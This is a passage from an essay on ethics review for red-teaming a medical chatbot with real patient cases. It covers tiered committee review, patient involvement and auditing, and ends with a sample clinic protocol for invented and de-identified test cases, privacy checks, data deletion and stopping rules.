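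Giving committees more work could make these problems worse. At OHRP's workshop, Eric Mah of the University of California, San Diego, warned of "mission creep" for already overworked review boards.

### Faster and better review

Ethics review need not delay some of the most urgent tests. A developer that suspects its model gives dangerous advice about overdoses can test for it the same day with invented users, without needing a committee's approval. Delay matters more when a fault appears only in real conversations, or when a team must act on a new kind of failure within days. Much of the evidence that review is slow comes from researchers, who have an obvious interest in less of it, but their complaints are too common to dismiss.

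Committees can work faster by spending less time on safer projects. The Ada Lovelace Institute describes a British university where one or two committee members can approve low-risk work, while riskier projects go to the full committee. Duke Health, an American hospital system, sorts its medical algorithms into three risk levels and gives the highest the most attention. In red-teaming, tests with invented cases could go ahead without review, one person could approve tests of disguised cases on a hospital's own computers, and a small committee could consider any plan to send real cases to an outside company.

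A committee can also approve a kind of test once, so that a team doesn't have to apply each time a new model comes out. Such a standing protocol might cover up to 100 disguised cases sent to a named provider under a particular contract. The team would need new approval only if the provider, the contract or the type of case changed. This would answer most of the objection about urgent tests, if someone wrote the protocol before the emergency.

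Committees need technical members, but they also lack other kinds of knowledge. Michael Pencina of Duke told the OHRP workshop about nurses who refused to use an algorithm because it didn't match their experience. After the developers involved them in rebuilding it, the nurses liked it and used it. Patients could also help a committee by contributing their experience.

Speakers at the workshop disagreed about how far to take this. Reid Blackman, an ethics consultant, argued that the public is generally poorly informed about AI, and that there are too many models to consult people on each one. Pencina thought that patients who contribute data can help with particular tasks, such as designing consent forms. Blackman's argument is much stronger for a company that replays a million conversations, where it is hard to say who could represent all those users, than for a clinic that can ask two of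 its own patients to read a letter.

Singh and colleagues think that public red-teaming involves people too late, since volunteers can test a system only after a company has built it. They ask whether the public is "an object being secured, or a resource being used". Patients whose records go into a test without their knowledge are plainly being used as a resource. The clinic could change that by asking patients which failures they fear most before it chooses test cases. They may care more about a chatbot that dismisses their pain than about one that misses a rare disease.

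Auditing a project afterwards can replace some advance review, but not when real patient cases are sent outside the clinic. An auditor can have files deleted if a team has kept them too long, but can't undo the disclosure once a provider's staff have read a patient's history. Later checks work better as an addition to advance review. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends reviewing high-risk projects at several stages, such as data collection and publication, and the Alan Turing Institute in London already does something similar. Reviews at these later stages would catch problems that nobody could foresee at the start, including an answer that reveals more about a patient than the prompt did.

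Making companies accept any of this is harder. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* suggests that funders could require independent review as a condition of funding. Conferences also have some influence. In 2020, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, required authors to describe their work's effects on society, then moved to a checklist in 2021 after some researchers objected to the burden. Hospitals may have more influence than either, because they could refuse to buy a chatbot from a company that won't explain how it handles the conversations it tests on.

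Review will still take some time. Blackman told the OHRP workshop that it is pointless to pretend otherwise, and that developers should be told the time is needed to avoid hurting people.

### A protocol for the twelve clinicians

The following protocol cuts the number of real cases from 300 to 100, and the clinic sends those 100 only after the chatbot has done well enough on 200 invented ones. The dates are examples.

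| Date in 2027 | Step | Who does it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Write down the decision, the chatbot version and the failures that would rule it out | Medical director | Judgement |
| March | Write and run 200 invented cases | The twelve clinicians | Evidence that invented cases expose faults; judgement on the number |
| Early April | Review the plan for the real cases | Privacy officer, outside reviewer and two patients | Judgement |
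| Mid-April | Draw 100 cases at random and write to the patients | Records manager | Evidence from statistics and patient surveys; judgement on the number |
| Late May | Remove identifiers on the clinic's own computer, then read every case | Records manager, then a second colleague | Evidence from tests of the software |
| Late May | Try to trace the patients | A colleague who knows the area | Limited evidence, mainly one small trial |
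| 1 June | Send the first 40 real cases through a contracted account | The twelve clinicians | Evidence from providers' terms; judgement on the number |
| 8 June | Decide whether to send the other 60 | Medical director | Evidence from statistics; judgement on the acceptable failure rate |
| 31 July | Destroy the list that links cases to patients | Records manager | Judgement |
| 14 September | Delete the real prompts and answers | Records manager | Judgement |

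The invented cases cover the dangers the clinicians already have in mind. If the chatbot fails badly enough to be ruled out, the test ends in March and no patient's data has left the clinic.

The 100 real cases help estimate how often the chatbot fails on the clinic's own patients. If it gave dangerous advice in 8 of them, the true rate would probably lie between 4 and 15 per cent. With 24 failures in 300 cases, the range would be 5 to 12 per cent. Using 200 more people's histories would make the estimate somewhat more precise, but a clinic that won't accept a failure rate of 4 per cent would reject the chatbot either way. A clinic that would accept a rate of up to 10 per cent might reasonably want more cases.

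Some cases in the sample will be impossible to disguise without losing the medical point. If Ingrid Solberg's is one of them, the records manager removes it and asks a clinician who has never met her to invent a case about an inherited movement disorder and a dangerous job, perhaps one about a roofer whose mother had Huntington's disease. The clinic reports how many cases it removed this way and how many patients objected, because its failure rate no longer covers those people.

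The records manager, rather than the twelve clinicians, removes the identifiers, because the clinicians know the patients and want the test to go ahead. On the same assumptions as before, software with 98 per cent recall would leave an identifier in about 18 of the 100 cases. A second colleague therefore reads every case and also checks that the software hasn't changed the medical details.

A third colleague then plays the attacker, as in the exercise by Jansen and colleagues. Someone new to the project is less likely to assume that the disguise works. The colleague should try all 100 cases, because if they tried only 20 and failed every time, as many as 14 per cent of the cases could still be traceable. Five minutes on each case takes about a day, and the ten most distinctive should get an hour each. The colleague can use a search engine, but shouldn't paste a whole case into it.

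The choice of service depends on what the clinic's staff will use. The clinicians run the invented cases on the ordinary app and on a version under a health-data contract, with training off and the shortest storage period available. If the two versions give clearly different advice, the clinic has to decide which it wants to assess. The clinicians enter real cases only in the contracted version. Before they do, the clinic gets the provider to confirm in writing that it permits the test and how long the provider keeps flagged prompts. The clinicians keep web search, memory and feedback buttons off for real cases, but can test those features with invented ones.

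The privacy officer, an ethics committee member from a partner hospital and two patients review the plan. At least one of the two professionals must understand the provider's settings. The patients see the letter and an invented example, because real cases would expose the people in them. Either professional can refuse approval, and none of the twelve clinicians has a vote. The approval lasts a year and covers new versions of the same chatbot, as long as the contract and the type of case stay the same.

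For every exchange, the clinicians log the case number, date, chatbot version, settings, full prompt, full answer and grade. A screenshot of a bad answer isn't enough, because it may leave out the earlier messages that led to it. The log stays in one file on the clinic's computer, and the system records who opens it.

The log is needed to check results, but keeping it conflicts with protecting patients. The clinic therefore keeps the real exchanges only until 14 September, which gives a second person three months to check the grades for mistakes. After that, it keeps only their grades. It can keep the invented exchanges for as long as they are useful, so another team can repeat that part of the test at any time.

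The records manager keeps the list linking case numbers to patients locked away until 31 July. Withdrawals alone wouldn't require keeping it that long, but the clinic would need it to warn patients after a breach. In mid-July, the clinic asks the provider whether it has kept any flagged prompts. If it has, or if it won't answer, the list stays locked away until any copies are due for deletion.

The privacy officer can stop the test, and any clinician can pause it. The test pauses automatically if someone finds a name or record number in a prompt already sent, if a chatbot response appears to identify a patient, or if the provider flags the account or changes its terms. The privacy officer then follows the contact list, and the test resumes only after someone has rechecked every unsent case.

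The test also stops once the clinic has its answer. If 10 of the first 40 real cases produce dangerous advice, the true rate is very unlikely to be below 14 per cent, and the clinic does not need to send the other 60 histories. If none of the 40 produces dangerous advice, the true rate could still be as high as 7 per cent, so a clinic that wants to rule out anything above 3 per cent would have to send the remaining 60.
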